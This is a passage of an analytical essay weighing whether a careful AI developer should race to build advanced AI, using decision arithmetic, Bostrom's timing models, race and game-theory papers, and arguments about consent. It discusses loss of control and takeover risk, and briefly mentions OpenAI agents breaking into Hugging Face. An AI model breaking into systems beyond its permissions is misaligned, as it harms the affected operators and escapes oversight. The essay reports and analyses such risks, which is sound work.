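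Schmidt argues from a possible benefit to building now, with only a claim about human coordination in between. He does at least state that claim, but it doesn't help his argument much. If people can't work together to cut emissions, it is unclear why they would work together to carry out an AGI's plan for cutting them.

The AI Now Institute also complains that AGI has no agreed definition. Companies like OpenAI took up the term in the 2010s, at first as shorthand for machines that would rival and then surpass human intelligence, but OpenAI's agreement with Microsoft reportedly defines it as AI that can make $100 billion in profits. A developer can easily switch claims when the word has such different meanings, so a critic should ask which meaning the developer intends before debating whether to race to build it.

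Zvi Mowshowitz, who writes a widely read newsletter on AI, criticizes Amodei's essay more specifically in *On The Adolescence of Technology*. He titles his discussion of the essay's closing pages "Oh Well Back To Racing". He accuses Amodei of caricaturing people who are more worried than Amodei is, and of warning everyone against taking the danger seriously enough to demand sacrifices.

The accusation of caricature is partly fair. Amodei first rejects the view that AI will *inevitably* seek power and destroy humanity, and he doesn't name anyone who holds it, which is a kind of weak-manning. But he then accepts the more moderate view that some AI systems could become dangerous in unpredictable ways.

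A bigger problem is that Amodei requires more evidence from the pessimists than from himself. He says they mistake "a vague conceptual argument about high-level incentives" for proof, and that outsiders don't realise how often clean-sounding stories turn out to be wrong. But he relies on the same kind of story when he argues that the world can't slow down because AI is immensely valuable to states and nobody could enforce an agreement, so China would never stop. He writes that nothing in the essay is meant to communicate certainty about the dangers, yet he expresses a good deal of certainty that a slowdown is impossible.

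Other critics have made the same point by asking what he would need to know. Would China refuse even if a group of countries bargained seriously? How would governments' views change after a frightening accident? Could anyone hide a training run that needs enormous numbers of chips, and could AI systems help catch those who tried? He answers none of these questions. But the same standard applies to people who are confident that an agreement would work. Developers might learn to spread their computing across many hidden sites, and a slowdown could then last only a few years.

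Amodei could argue in his defence that people have centuries of experience with rivalry between states and none with superhuman AI, so perhaps they can be more confident about politics than about alignment. But that experience includes successful agreements. In September, ABC News reported that Amodei himself had cited Cold War treaties that capped the number of missiles while leaving each side able to deter the other.

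Mowshowitz also quotes another critic, Harlan Stewart, who accuses Amodei of reversing the burden of proof. In 2023 Anthropic said it should assume it might be in a nearly hopeless situation until it had sufficient evidence otherwise. In 2026 Amodei wrote that much more significant action would require "stronger evidence of imminent, concrete danger than we have today". The two statements are more compatible than Stewart suggests, because the first was about how Anthropic should behave, while Amodei was mostly discussing when governments should force everyone to act. But a company that really assumed its situation might be nearly hopeless would probably want tough rules sooner, and would not wait for new evidence before restraining itself.

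### Developers' reply

Developers can reply that their argument is not a disguise because it hides nothing. Anthropic openly calls its strategy a bet, and Amodei writes about the risk of AI exterminating humanity, the rivals who would carry on without his company, and the trillions of dollars that make restraint difficult. A reader who finishes his essay knows that he intends to keep building and roughly why.

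This is a good reply, and comments by Mowshowitz, one of Amodei's harsher critics, help to confirm it. He says that people should already have "priced in" Anthropic's commitment to racing, and he finds the essay consistent with what Amodei had said before. He does complain that "autonomy risks" is too mild a name for AI taking over the world. The name is too mild, but the section under that heading is blunt about what could happen.

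Anthropic's defenders can also make the argument without mentioning benefits. In a June 2026 discussion of *When AI Builds Itself*, a publication from the Anthropic Institute, one reader reasoned that a lab should stop if doom is nearly certain; if the chance of doom is somewhere in the middle, it should stay ahead, provided its better alignment outweighs the extra speed it brings to the whole industry. That proviso is what a sceptic would want to dispute, and the reader stated it openly. But the reader doesn't speak for Anthropic, so the company can't take credit for this openness unless it defends the same condition itself.

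### Three other diagnoses

The build-first argument could be wrong without being a motte-and-bailey. Three other faults are easy to confuse with one, and each requires different evidence.

| Diagnosis | What has gone wrong | Evidence that would show it |
|---|---|---|
| Motte-and-bailey | The speaker defends a different claim from the one under attack | Exchanges in which the speaker retreats and then returns |
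| Missing premise | The conclusion doesn't follow from what the speaker has said | The speaker's own argument, written out step by step |
| Overconfident probability | The speaker is surer of a premise than the evidence allows | Comparable cases, rival forecasts, and what happened next |
| Reason invented after the decision | The stated reason didn't produce the decision | Earlier documents, and conduct when the reason weakens |

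In *AI as a Trojan horse race*, Katja Grace (2026) points out that people can race even when their situation doesn't reward racing. Grace imagines chess champions playing fiercely in a place where all the prizes are for checkers. Similarly, several cities might hurry to drag wooden horses through their gates before their enemies do, without knowing whether the horses contain treasure or soldiers. The other cities' hurry doesn't make it wise to join in, so an argument for racing also needs the premise that the situation rewards it.

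Developers who justify speed by pointing to a race need a further premise, that going fast is in their interest even after accounting for the danger the AI might pose. Grace says people also use the idea of a race as an excuse to give up on coordination, because they assume that nobody with so much to win would agree to stop. But a rival who came to suspect that the AI was dangerous would have a selfish reason not to build it. A developer can supply the missing premise and argue for it, and one who does so when asked was probably not hiding it.

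**An overconfident probability.** Here the speaker has stated all the premises but is too sure of one. Dung and Hellrigel-Holderbaum raise this kind of objection when they argue that supporters of racing underestimate its risks and overestimate what the winner would gain. Events can help to show whether a speaker was too sure. Berkowitz (2026), in *AI's most powerful CEOs hit the brakes*, reports that the four biggest AI companies endorsed a slower pace within nine hours on 12 September. Less than eight months earlier, Amodei had called substantial slowing "fundamentally untenable". The endorsements don't refute him, because endorsing a slowdown is much easier than carrying one out. But they suggest he was too sure, since they should have surprised anyone who shared his confidence.

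This diagnosis fits his January argument best of the four. He stated and defended his premise about rivals, but with a certainty he wouldn't have accepted from a pessimist.

The argument could also be a reason invented after the decision to build. Quartz reads the January essay partly as a positioning statement. Amodei describes trillions of dollars as a trap while helping to lead the pursuit of that money, and he presents Anthropic as the company that voices its worries publicly. His financial interest is a good reason to check his argument carefully, but it can't show that the argument is wrong or that he doesn't believe it.

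The dates when a developer gave its reasons are better evidence than guesses about its motives. Altman wrote about beating Google before OpenAI existed, so OpenAI's founders didn't make up that reason afterwards. Anthropic published its case for working at the frontier in 2023, after it had already trained Claude, so only earlier documents could show whether the same reasons led it to start. By 2026 it had added another reason, the influence that commercial success brings. A company that had made up its mind in advance might add a reason like this, but so might one that had honestly discovered that success was useful. The best evidence is a developer's record of what it did when its stated reason stopped applying or became expensive to act on.

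### When a whole industry shows the pattern

An industry's argument can work as a motte-and-bailey even if everyone in the industry is consistent. Suppose one executive describes the diseases AI could cure if companies build it carefully, and another tells everybody to build it as fast as they can. When critics object to the speed, the industry's defenders cite the possible cures and the emphasis on care, but companies continue at the same speed once the criticism stops.

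The people making these arguments do differ. Slashdot's *Anthropic Commits to Independent AI Evaluators, Wants Slower Development* (2026) quotes a report from a San Francisco conference where Amodei repeated his call for a slowdown, while the chief executive of the chip-maker Nvidia advised, "Run as fast as you can." The investor Marc Andreessen's *Techno-Optimist Manifesto* is even less conditional. In the passages that Oldenburg and Papyshev quote in *The Stories We Govern By*, Andreessen holds that more technology can solve any material problem and treats regulation as an obstacle.

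Oldenburg and Papyshev compare that manifesto with one text from people who fear extinction and one from critics of AI's present harms. They conclude that each story makes AI's path look predetermined and so narrows the policies people consider. The comparison is weak evidence about the industry because it uses only one text per group and none from a frontier developer. Their conclusion also fits the extinction text poorly, since that text calls for governments to be able to switch AI development off.

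By Shackel's standard, a group is guilty of a motte-and-bailey only if its members claim to share a doctrine. Amodei and Nvidia's chief executive were disagreeing in public, not covering for each other. To support the charge, a critic would have to find advocates of speed citing the careful developers' hopes in their own defence, and careful developers letting them. It would be weak-manning to blame Amodei for what Nvidia says, and equally unfair to let Nvidia answer its critics with Amodei's essay. When advocates of speed do borrow the careful developers' case, the best response is to ask them to defend speed itself.

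## Does a larger benefit favour speed or delay?

The simple comparison (p − q)(G − B) doesn't show whether AI's enormous benefits would give a careful developer with no rivals a reason to hurry, because it leaves out what people lose by waiting. The philosopher Nick Bostrom made a famous argument for putting safety before speed and, 23 years later, a detailed case for moving fairly fast. The two arguments differ mainly in whose lives he counts.

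### Why one percentage point is worth ten million years

*Astronomical Waste* (Bostrom, 2003) begins with what sounds like an argument for haste. Stars are burning energy that could support people living good lives. If each star in the Virgo Supercluster, the group of galaxies that includes our own, could support ten billion people, every second of delay in settling it means losing more than ten trillion potential lives. If computers can run human minds, the loss is closer to 10²⁹ potential lives a second.

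Bostrom draws the opposite conclusion. A delay loses a small fraction of the future, while an existential catastrophe, which destroys intelligent life that originated on Earth or permanently and severely limits its potential, loses nearly all of it. He argues that a utilitarian who wants as much well-being as possible, no matter who enjoys it, should therefore accept a delay of over ten million years to cut the risk of such a catastrophe by one percentage point.

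The figure comes from how long galaxies last, which is billions of years. Suppose the good future lasts T years and each year contains an amount of good V. A year's delay loses V. Cutting the risk by x gains x × V × T, which makes up for a year's delay when x = 1/T. If T is a billion years, cutting the risk by one percentage point makes up for a delay of a hundredth of that, or ten million years.

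V has dropped out, so the answer is the same whether the future holds ten trillion lives a second or only ten. This is because a larger V makes delay and catastrophe worse in the same proportion. A longer future, however, favours patience. On this view, a developer who says that AI will do good for millions of years has given a reason for care, but saying that it will do a great deal of good each year supports neither care nor speed.

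The argument assumes that a good life in the distant future counts as much as one today. Someone who discounts the future by 3% a year in effect treats an endless future as worth about 33 years, so they would accept a year's delay only if it cut the risk by at least about three percentage points. Utilitarians commonly reject this kind of discounting.

Waiting is also risky if something else might destroy civilisation in the meantime. If wars and engineered pandemics have a 0.1% chance of doing so each year, and a safe AI would remove that danger, then a year's delay must cut the risk from AI by about 0.1 percentage points to be worthwhile. That is small, but a million times more than 1/T. *A simple model of AGI deployment risk* (Binder, 2021) weighs the risk from AI against these other dangers. Binder was surprised at how easily a risk of a few percent could be a rational gamble for humanity.

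### If only people alive today count

Many people care much more about those who already exist than about people who might exist in a million years. Bostrom also considered this position, known as a person-affecting view, in 2003. It holds that extinction is bad because it cuts existing lives short, not because it prevents new ones. If some people alive now might live to enjoy the benefits, it matters when the benefits arrive as well as whether they do. Someone with this view has to weigh the risk that people will die of old age first against the risk of a catastrophe that kills everyone, and should care more about speed.

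In *Optimal Timing for Superintelligence*, Bostrom (2026) compares building superintelligence to risky surgery for a condition that will otherwise be fatal, since 170,000 people die every day without it. He assumes that people have an average of 40 years left, and that a successful superintelligence would keep everyone's risk of death at that of a healthy 20-year-old, about 0.07% a year, which would give them another 1,400 years on average. If the only choices are launching now and never launching, launching gives people a longer expected life when (1 − x) × 1,400 is more than 40, where x is the chance that it kills everyone. This holds for any risk below 97%. If AI added only 20 years to people's lives, the limit would be 33%.

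But people who wait don't have to wait forever. Bostrom therefore lets the risk fall each year as safety research progresses, and finds the launch date that gives people the most expected years of life. These are some of the waits in *Optimal Timing for Superintelligence*:

| Yearly fall in risk | 5% risk now | 20% risk now | 50% risk now | 95% risk now |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | No wait | No wait | No wait | No wait |
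| 10% | No wait | 8 months | 9.4 years | 15.5 years |
| 50% | 7 months | 2.6 years | 3.9 years | 4.8 years |
| 90% | 8 months | 1.3 years | 1.7 years | 2 years |

People may as well launch now if waiting barely helps, and they needn't wait long if it helps very quickly. Most of these waits are trivial by the standards of *Astronomical Waste* but very long for an industry whose leaders are about a month apart.

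Bostrom then supposes that safety research speeds up once researchers have the real system to study. In one scenario, the system would normally arrive in five years, and the risk falls by 5% a year until then. Once the system exists, the risk falls at a rate of 70% a year for nearly four months, then 25% a year for the next year. Someone who started with a 20% risk and controlled the whole schedule would build the system at once, study it for 1.3 years, and launch it 3.7 years before it would otherwise have existed. Bostrom calls this approach "swift to harbor, slow to berth".

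Bostrom chose these rates for illustration. The advice to hurry at first depends on that burst of progress and on researchers being able to keep an extremely capable system in a laboratory for 16 months without it doing any harm. The OpenAI agents that broke into Hugging Face were far less capable than the system he has in mind.

Bostrom says his analysis doesn't by itself support any particular policy. In the online discussion of *Optimal Timing for Superintelligence*, he adds that the person-affecting view is not the one he would endorse all things considered. The AI researcher Jan Kulveit worries there that people will still quote the paper as a general case for acceleration. Clark (2026), one of Anthropic's founders, headed his summary of the paper in the newsletter *Import AI 445* "Superintelligence could save and extend lives, so we should go for it". That headline omits the condition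 that only people alive today count.

### What a year's delay costs

About 60 million of the world's 8.2 billion people, or 0.73%, die each year. Suppose that AI would end those deaths if it went well. Each percentage point of risk that it kills everyone amounts to 82 million expected deaths, so a year's delay breaks even if it cuts that risk by 60/82, or about 0.73, percentage points. The break-even reduction is smaller if AI is very dangerous, because AI can save those 60 million people only if it goes well. At a 50% risk, it is about 0.37 points.

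This calculation reveals a problem with Bostrom's waiting times. He gives everybody the same 2.5% chance of dying each year, chosen so that they have an average of 40 years left. That would mean about 205 million deaths a year, more than three times as many as his own figure of 170,000 a day implies. Most people are young enough that they are very unlikely to die next year. His model therefore overstates the harm of a short delay, although it understates the harm of a very long one.

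The difference is large. If p is the current risk and safety research reduces it at a rate k, another year removes about kp of risk. It also costs people about m₀(1 − p) − m₁ of their chance of a long life, where m₀ and m₁ are the yearly death rates before and after AI. These are equal when

p = (m₀ − m₁)/(k + m₀),

and that is the point at which people should stop waiting. If the risk falls by 10% a year, Bostrom's death rate puts that point at about 19%, so someone who starts at 20% waits eight months. The actual death rate puts it at about 6%, which takes more than 11 years to reach, or somewhat less once one allows for today's population getting older. The correction matters less in Bostrom's later models, where people also discount the future.

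The break-even figure of 0.73 points leaves out how many years of life people gain or lose. Most people who die in a given year are old. If AI cured today's diseases without stopping ageing, each death it prevented might add ten years of life, while extinction would take an average of 40 years from each person. The figure would then fall to about 0.18 points. If AI gave everybody another 1,400 years, the old would lose almost as many years by dying as the young, and the figure would return to about 0.73. Making lives longer still would hardly change it, so a larger benefit favours speed only up to a point.

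Bostrom finds much the same for quality of life. Even if life after AI were 10,000 times better than life now, launching immediately would not always be right. People would mainly want to live to see it, and either a botched launch or an early death would prevent that.

The quality of life after AI has more effect on the best wait when people discount the future. In Bostrom's case of a 20% risk that falls by 10% a year, the best wait is eight months. A 3% discount rate lengthens it to 2.6 years, since most of the extra years of life are far off. If life after AI is also twice as good, the best wait drops to zero, because the improvement would begin at once. A modest aversion to gambling with one's lifespan brings it back up to 1.1 years.

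Stronger risk aversion can rule out the gamble almost entirely. *The Economics of p(doom)* (2025) models a planner who decides whether to build AI that would greatly speed up economic growth. The planner is fairly willing to risk extinction if growing wealth can raise welfare without limit. If extra wealth soon adds little to welfare, the planner will tolerate almost no risk, because even astronomical wealth would bring only a moderate benefit.

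Counting future people lowers the break-even figure. If extinction is twice as bad as the deaths of everyone alive, because it also ends humanity, the figure halves. If every future life counts in full, the figure falls to about a ten-millionth of a percentage point, plus an allowance for other dangers.

If AI's benefits arrive slowly, the result changes less than one might expect. Suppose doctors need ten years to turn AI's discoveries into treatments. Delaying AI by a year still postpones the treatments by a year, which leads to roughly a year's deaths, but a decade later. The delay leads to fewer deaths if AI would prevent only some of them, or if ordinary medicine would have prevented them anyway. Bostrom agrees that progress in longevity medicine would justify longer waits.

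### How much risk a year would remove

Whether a year's delay is worthwhile depends on how much it would reduce the risk, which nobody has measured. The reduction needed depends heavily on how large the risk is to begin with. If AI has a 1% chance of killing everyone, a year's delay has to remove nearly three-quarters of that risk to break even on the simple calculation. If the chance is 10%, the delay has to remove about 7% of the risk, and if it is 50%, less than 1%. Evan Hubinger of Anthropic thinks the chance is above 10%. Two people with the same ethics and the same opinion of safety research can therefore disagree about delay because one thinks AI is more dangerous.

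Gan (2026), in *Risk Ceilings and Development Deadlines*, estimates the value of delay using judgments from the AI Futures Project, a forecasting group. In the group's worked example, the chance that humans irreversibly lose control of AI is 75% if development goes at full speed and about 40% if governments cap the risk each company may take. Gan treats the cap as a 12-month pause at the start, which implies that each month of safety research removes 8.3% of all later danger. A year's delay would then lower the risk by 35 percentage points, nearly 50 times the break-even figure. But Gan's model assumes the group's guess about how much caution helps, so its result isn't evidence that the guess is right.

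Gan also cites much lower estimates of the risk, including surveys of AI researchers with medians of 5 to 10%. If a year's pause works as well as in Gan's scenario, it cuts a 5% risk to about 2%, and the delay is easily worthwhile even for someone who counts only people alive today. If safety research is a tenth as productive, the pause cuts the risk by less than half a percentage point, and the delay isn't worthwhile for that person.

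Delay alone does not reduce the danger. Gan separates the danger of having a model at a given level of capability from the danger of moving up to the next level. A slower developer still moves up through the same levels and spends longer at each, so the total danger rises unless researchers learn something useful in the extra time. In Gan's scenario, they learn more than four times as fast when a pause moves computing power into safety research as when all of it goes to customers. A developer that stopped training new models but had its researchers work on products might gain very little from a year's pause.

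A late pause also looks much worse on Gan's numbers than on Bostrom's. Bostrom assumes that a finished system does no harm until its developers launch it. In Gan's scenario, just running the model at the end of full-speed development carries a risk of about 45% a month, while a year's pause at the start adds less than 2% in total. Neither figure is a measurement, but anyone who wants developers to hurry now and pause later needs good evidence that those developers can contain what they build.

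A badly designed pause could even increase the risk. Bostrom lists more than a dozen ways this could happen. For example, development might move to less scrupulous builders or into secret military programmes, or chips and algorithms might keep improving in the meantime, so that AI advances dangerously fast when the pause ends.

### Who may take the gamble

Even if a gamble is worthwhile on average, a company may not have the right to take it. Häggström (2025), in *Advanced AI and the ethics of risking everything*, imagines a taxi driver who wants to jump a rising bridge, which would save five minutes at a 1% risk of killing everyone in the car. The driver at least asks the passengers, whereas AI companies have asked hardly any of the eight billion people whose lives they may be risking.

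Häggström admits that requiring everyone's consent would be too strict, because one person could then veto any large project. He instead wants democratic consent, given through elections in which AI risk is a central issue that voters understand. In *Full speed ahead!*, his reply to Bostrom's 2026 paper, he suggests that a solid majority of the world's population should agree before anyone builds superintelligence. He also complains that Bostrom doesn't mention consent.

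It is also unclear what people would be consenting to. The computer scientist Scott Aaronson has said that he would accept a 2% risk of extinction from continued AI development. Häggström points out that companies can't apply such a limit separately to each new model, because after 35 releases with a 2% risk each, humanity would more likely be extinct than alive.

Supporters of speed can reply that nobody consented to delay either. Bostrom argues that people who are old, sick or poor generally have the most to gain from an early launch, so a healthy majority that votes to wait may be condemning a minority who can't. This is a good reply, so a government that imposes a delay owes those people a justification. But that doesn't entitle AI companies to decide, just as a surgeon who knows that a patient will die without an operation still has to ask the patient.

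Developers can offer only limited reassurance by saying that they are risking their own lives too. Binder finds that selfish people who value their own survival should be willing to take bigger gambles than would be rational for humanity as a whole. A chief executive who hopes to live for centuries, for example, may sincerely accept a risk that is far too high for everyone else.

Surveys regularly find that more Americans are concerned than excited about AI, which gives little support to companies that say they are hurrying for the public's sake. The surveys are weak evidence about whether people would accept Bostrom's gamble, because many of the concerned may be thinking of jobs or schools rather than extinction, and Americans are only about 4% of the people at risk. But an American company that claims to be hurrying for the public still has to explain why so many people in its own country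 are uneasy about what it is building.

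## Calculating when a careful developer should join the race

Bostrom calculates waiting times by assuming that one builder controls the schedule. A developer with rivals has less control, because the rivals may build AI first if the developer waits and may speed up if it joins the race. Whether it should join depends on four quantities, which don't include the size of AI's benefits.

### The condition for entering

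Let c be the chance of a good outcome if the careful developer leads, and r the chance if a rival leads. Let w be the chance that the careful developer takes the lead if it enters. Let d be the loss of safety, whoever leads, because one more competitor speeds everyone up.

If the careful developer stays out, a rival leads and the chance of a good outcome is r. If it enters, the chance is

wc + (1 − w)r − d.

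Subtracting r leaves w(c − r) − d, so entering helps only if

w(c − r) > d.

The left side is the value of the developer's extra care, reduced by the chance that the developer never gets to use it. The right side is the harm to everyone from adding another competitor. The reader who defended Anthropic in June 2026 stated much the same condition in words.

As in the earlier comparison of racing with its alternatives, the size of the benefit multiplies both sides and cancels out, so it doesn't affect who should build AI.

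Here are two invented examples:

| | Slightly more careful developer | Much more careful developer |
|---|---|---|
| w, chance of getting the lead | 0.3 | 0.5 |
| c, chance of a good outcome if it leads | 0.80 | 0.80 |
| r, chance if a rival leads | 0.70 | 0.60 |
| d, safety lost by entering | 0.05 | 0.05 |
| Good outcome if it stays out | 70% | 60% |
| Good outcome if it enters | 68% | 65% |

Entering lowers the chance of safe AI by two percentage points in the first example and raises it by five in the second. The developer is equally good at building safe AI in both, so to decide whether to enter, it also has to know how good its rivals are. With a 30% chance of leading, it would need to be about 17 points better than them to offset a five-point loss of safety.

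The relevant rival is the developer that would otherwise lead. If an American company mostly takes the lead from another American company, r should describe that company rather than the most reckless developer in the world.

Developers may object that a good outcome would be less good if a rival brought it about. In the first example, this makes entering worthwhile once a rival's success is worth less than about 92% of the developer's own. Only this ratio matters, so the size of the benefit still cancels out. Most people can easily believe that a competitor's good outcome would be 8% worse than theirs. If three equally careful developers all believe it, all three will enter, and the world will bear the downsides of three extra competitors without getting any extra care.

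They may also object that entering brings the benefits sooner. The earlier break-even figure was 0.73 points for a year, so a month is worth about 0.06 points to someone who counts only people alive today, far less than a d of five points.

### Options besides racing and staying out

The much more careful developer does five points better by entering than by doing nothing. It could also stay out and press for a coordinated slowdown. Suppose a slowdown would give an 85% chance of a good outcome, and that the attempt succeeds with probability a. If it fails, a rival leads as before. The chance of a good outcome is then

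0.85a + 0.60(1 − a),

which is better than the 65% from entering if a is above 20%. If a is 40%, the chance is 70%, and the developer that seemed to gain five points by entering has actually lost five. Leaving out the slowdown makes entry look better than it is, because the developer has compared it with a poor alternative.

A developer can reply that it will race and press for an agreement at the same time, which is roughly what Amodei has done since September. That is a good reply if entering the race was already worthwhile. With the same numbers, an outsider with a 30% chance of getting an agreement has a 67.5% chance of a good outcome. A developer inside the race needs only a 12.5% chance of an agreement to match that, because its odds of a good outcome are better if talks fail. But the slightly more careful developer would need a 38% chance, so racing would have to make an agreement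 more likely than staying out would.

The gap in risk between racing and a slowdown might be much larger than in these examples. *Prizes, Shared Hazard, and the Speed of Frontier AI* (Gan, 2026) models three labs that compete for a commercial prize and share the risk of catastrophe. In the model, racing labs take 18 months to get from AI that automates machine-learning engineering to AI that surpasses human scientists in every field, with a 75% chance of catastrophe. If all three followed the same rule on how much computing power to put into research, this would take 69 months and the risk would fall to 4.1%. On those figures, a 7% chance of getting the rule is worth as much as a five-percentage-point cut in risk from joining the race.

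Gan again took the starting figures from the AI Futures Project and fitted the strength of the contest to them, so the model can't confirm them. It is more useful for showing what happens if one lab adopts the slower pace alone. The lab's rivals slow only part of the way, and the industry gets only part of the benefit. Even if every lab kept going at full speed but devoted 25% of its computing power to safety instead of 5%, the risk from racing would still be about 54%.

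A developer can also choose how fast to go. Going faster raises w but may also raise d, so each increase in speed is worthwhile only if the extra w times (c − r) exceeds the extra d. Suppose the much more careful developer could raise its chance of leading from 50% to 60% by trying to stay in front instead of following a few months behind. This would add two points of safety, but if it also made rivals hurry enough to reduce safety by three points, the developer should follow.

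Finally, a careful organisation could try to raise r by helping its rivals. *Let's think about slowing down AI* (Grace, 2022) models a case where this is better than racing, even though the rival puts everything into speed and has somewhat worse values, and a developer that puts everything into safety has no chance of winning. In the model, half of the developer's safety work carries over to the rival. Unaligned AI has a 14% chance of ending in doom or a mediocre future that nobody can change, and this shared work roughly halves that chance. That reduction is worth more in the model than an even chance of winning the race without safety.

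Grace warns that the model is flawed and sensitive to its numbers. The rival might ignore the research, and Anthropic would say that nobody can do the best research without frontier models. But a developer that wants to justify racing also has to show that racing is better than doing this research instead.

### Why competitors cut corners

So far d has been an invented number. Armstrong, Bostrom and Shulman (2013), in *Racing to the Precipice*, show how competition could produce it. Their model works like this:

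1. Several teams compete to build the first AI. Each has a random level of skill between 0 and a maximum, μ.
2. Each team chooses a level of safety between 0 (no precautions) and 1 (total safety).
3. A team's score is its skill minus its safety, and the team with the highest score wins.
4. The winner's safety level is the chance that its AI works. If it doesn't work, there is a disaster.
5. A team gets 1 if its own AI works, 0 if there is a disaster, and 1 − e if a rival's AI works.

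The letter e stands for enmity. At e = 0 a team doesn't care who succeeds, and at e = 1 it thinks a rival's success is as bad as a disaster. Skill mostly decides who wins when μ is large, but a team can gain a lot by cutting corners when μ is small.

Suppose there are n teams and none of them knows how skilled anyone is, including itself. If a team lowers its safety s by a tiny amount ε, its chance of winning rises by ε/μ. Winning instead of losing is worth se, because the AI works with probability s and the team prefers its own success by e. The cost is an extra chance ε of disaster if it wins, which happens one time in n. The team stops cutting corners when the gain and the cost are equal:

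se/μ = 1/n, so s = μ/(en),

or total safety if that comes to more than 1. The chance of disaster is 1 − s.

Armstrong and his colleagues also work out what happens when teams know more about one another. With μ = 2, their formulas give these chances of disaster:

| Teams | Enmity | Nobody knows any team's skill | Each team knows its own | Everyone knows everyone's |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 2 | 0.5 | 0% | 19% | 23% |
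| 2 | 1 | 0% | 33% | 42% |
| 5 | 0.5 | 20% | 44% | 45% |
| 5 | 1 | 60% | 67% | 67% |

More teams, more hostility, and more knowledge of the teams' skill all make disaster more likely in this model. When all the teams know one another's skill, the most skilled team always wins, and its safety level is its lead divided by e, the level of hostility. A leader with a tiny lead therefore takes almost no precautions. This is uncomfortable in late 2026, when public benchmarks show that the two leading companies are about a month apart.

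However, extra teams make the race safer if each team knows only its own skill and skill matters a great deal. With μ = 5 and e = 0.5, going from two teams to five cuts the risk from 3% to 1.3%, because only unskilled teams cut corners on safety, and an unskilled team is unlikely to beat four others. Learning about a rival's capabilities can also make the race safer. *Uncertainty, Information, and Risk in International Technology Races* finds that such learning has two opposing effects, one of which is that states compete less when they discover their capabilities are far apart.

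The model is unfavorable to the build-first argument because all its teams have the same motives. None is more careful by nature, so c − r is zero for an ordinary newcomer. When μ = 2, e = 1 and no team knows any team's skill, including its own, adding a third team raises the chance of disaster from zero to 33%.

A newcomer could refuse to cut corners, but it would be slower. Suppose μ and e are both 1 and two rivals have settled on a safety level of 0.5. A third team that matched them would win a third of the time. If it insisted on total safety, it would win only about 4% of the time. Its extra care would then raise the chance of a good outcome by about two percentage points, before counting any hurry it caused. Rendall and colleagues similarly argue that AGI is faster and easier to build without regard for safety, so the people least concerned about safety may get there first. A developer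 therefore can't simply assume that w and c are both high.

Fernández Domingos and Han (2026), in *Falling Behind Drives Unsafe Development in an Idealised AI Race Experiment*, looked for this behaviour in people. In each round, paired players chose between safe development, which moved them one step, and unsafe development, which moved them one and a half steps and paid more. Unsafe moves raised the risk that a player who won or tied would suffer a setback, up to a maximum of 10%, 60% or 90%. Many players chose unsafe development even when the maximum was 90%. Players were more likely to choose it after their opponent had, and tended to choose it more when they were behind.

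This is modest evidence that one competitor's haste makes others less careful. The researchers preregistered predictions about the level of risk and players' attitudes to risk, and both failed. They found the effects of opponents and position in a later exploratory analysis, and the effect of being ahead was statistically significant in only one of their two fullest models. The players also bore the risk alone, whereas everyone would suffer from an AI catastrophe.

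### Racing for a prize worth less than nothing

Competition can also draw developers into a race that none of them expects to be worth winning. In *The AGI Race and Existential Risk*, Bueno de Mesquita, Dziuda and Polborn (2026) model firms that divide scarce resources between speed and safety. Speed makes a firm more likely to reach AGI first, while safety makes doom less likely but slows the firm down. If more firms share the same total resources, they put a larger fraction into speed, so AGI becomes more likely to end in doom.

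In the model, firms expect to gain from achieving AGI if the market is below a critical market size. Above that size, achieving AGI has a negative expected value, but firms race anyway. Dziuda explains in UChicago Harris (2026) that a catastrophe would hit a firm whether or not it took part, so firms "may as well participate and hope to be the one that wins".

In a simplified example, winning is worth 10 to a firm, doom is worth −100, and the chance of doom is 20% whoever wins. The winner expects 0.8 × 10 − 0.2 × 100 = −12, and a loser expects −20. Every firm would prefer that nobody built AGI, an outcome worth 0, but if somebody is going to build it, each firm would rather be the winner. The winner would still be 8 better off than a loser if doom were worth −1,000,000, because both suffer it.

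Tan (2025), in *Strategic Preemption Under Shared Catastrophic Risk*, finds the same cancellation in a race to deploy AGI. Under conditions Tan calls the "suicide region", rational players deploy even though they expect a loss. A worse catastrophe enlarges that region because it lowers the expected payoff of deploying without giving either player a reason to wait.

The loss from doom cancels out only if the firm's choice doesn't affect the chance of doom, that is, if d is zero. Suppose joining gives a firm an even chance of winning but raises the chance of doom from 20% to 25%. Its expected payoff is then 0.5 × 0.75 × 10 − 0.25 × 100 = −21.25, which is worse than the −20 it expects from staying out. If the loss from doom were a million, joining would be far worse than staying out. An executive who says the danger will exist whatever the company does is assuming that d is zero, and should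 have to defend that assumption.

These models help explain why the heads of AI companies ask for regulation while spending billions on more powerful AI. A firm can sincerely want a rule that slows everybody and still want to win if there is no rule. But the firms in these models act in their own interest, and a firm with a selfish reason to race hasn't shown that its racing is good for anyone else.

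### If nobody can control the winning system

Tegmark objects to Amodei's entente strategy in *The Hopium Wars*. The winner of an arms race ends up better off than the loser, but in a "suicide race" both sides lose if either one finishes. Tegmark thinks the race to AGI is a suicide race because people are closer to building AGI than to knowing how to control it.

In terms of the inequality, c and r are both near zero. Suppose c is 3% and r is 1%. The careful developer is three times as likely to succeed as its rival, but even if it has a 50% chance of leading, joining adds only one percentage point to the chance of success. To answer Tegmark, developers therefore have to show that they would probably succeed. Showing that they are more careful than their rivals isn't enough, because he could grant that.

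Staying out doesn't help much either if a rival with a 1% chance of success goes ahead. One reader of the essay replied that the winning move is an agreement, which is different from not playing. The arithmetic supports this reader, because if Tegmark is right, the only thing that matters much is whether anyone builds AGI soon.

Tegmark wants countries to go ahead with "tool AI", which people can control and use for specific goals, under safety standards like those for drugs and aircraft. AGI would have to wait until its makers could give quantitative guarantees of safety. He thinks countries would adopt such standards out of self-interest, and that tool AI could supply most of the benefits people now hope for. But it is hard to decide which systems still count as tools. An AI that finds promising drugs is a tool, but one that runs a drug company's research for months might not be, and the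 company would have commercial reasons to move from the first to the second.

His case that c is near zero is weaker than his account of what would follow. He points out that nobody has published a real plan for controlling AGI, and he draws on his own group's safety research since 2017. This is a good reason to doubt any claim that c is 95%, but it doesn't establish whether c is 3% or 40%.

Dung and Hellrigel-Holderbaum argue against racing without assuming that control is nearly impossible. In their view, the winner may never gain a decisive advantage, because that could require a large lead, and other states could steal the leader's model or sabotage its data centres first. Alignment would also directly address only one of the five kinds of catastrophe they list. For example, a country that feared losing might still start a war, or the winner might misuse a perfectly obedient AI.

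Racing also leaves less time for safety research. If it makes development twice as fast, researchers have half as long to study each generation of models before the next one replaces it. This weakens the argument that safety research needs frontier models, because the research also needs time with them. Discovering that a model is dangerous also does little good if competition keeps the developer from stopping.

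Dung and Hellrigel-Holderbaum therefore change the payoffs in the prisoner's dilemma. If both sides race, each now gets 1 instead of 2, and a side that races alone gets 3 instead of 4:

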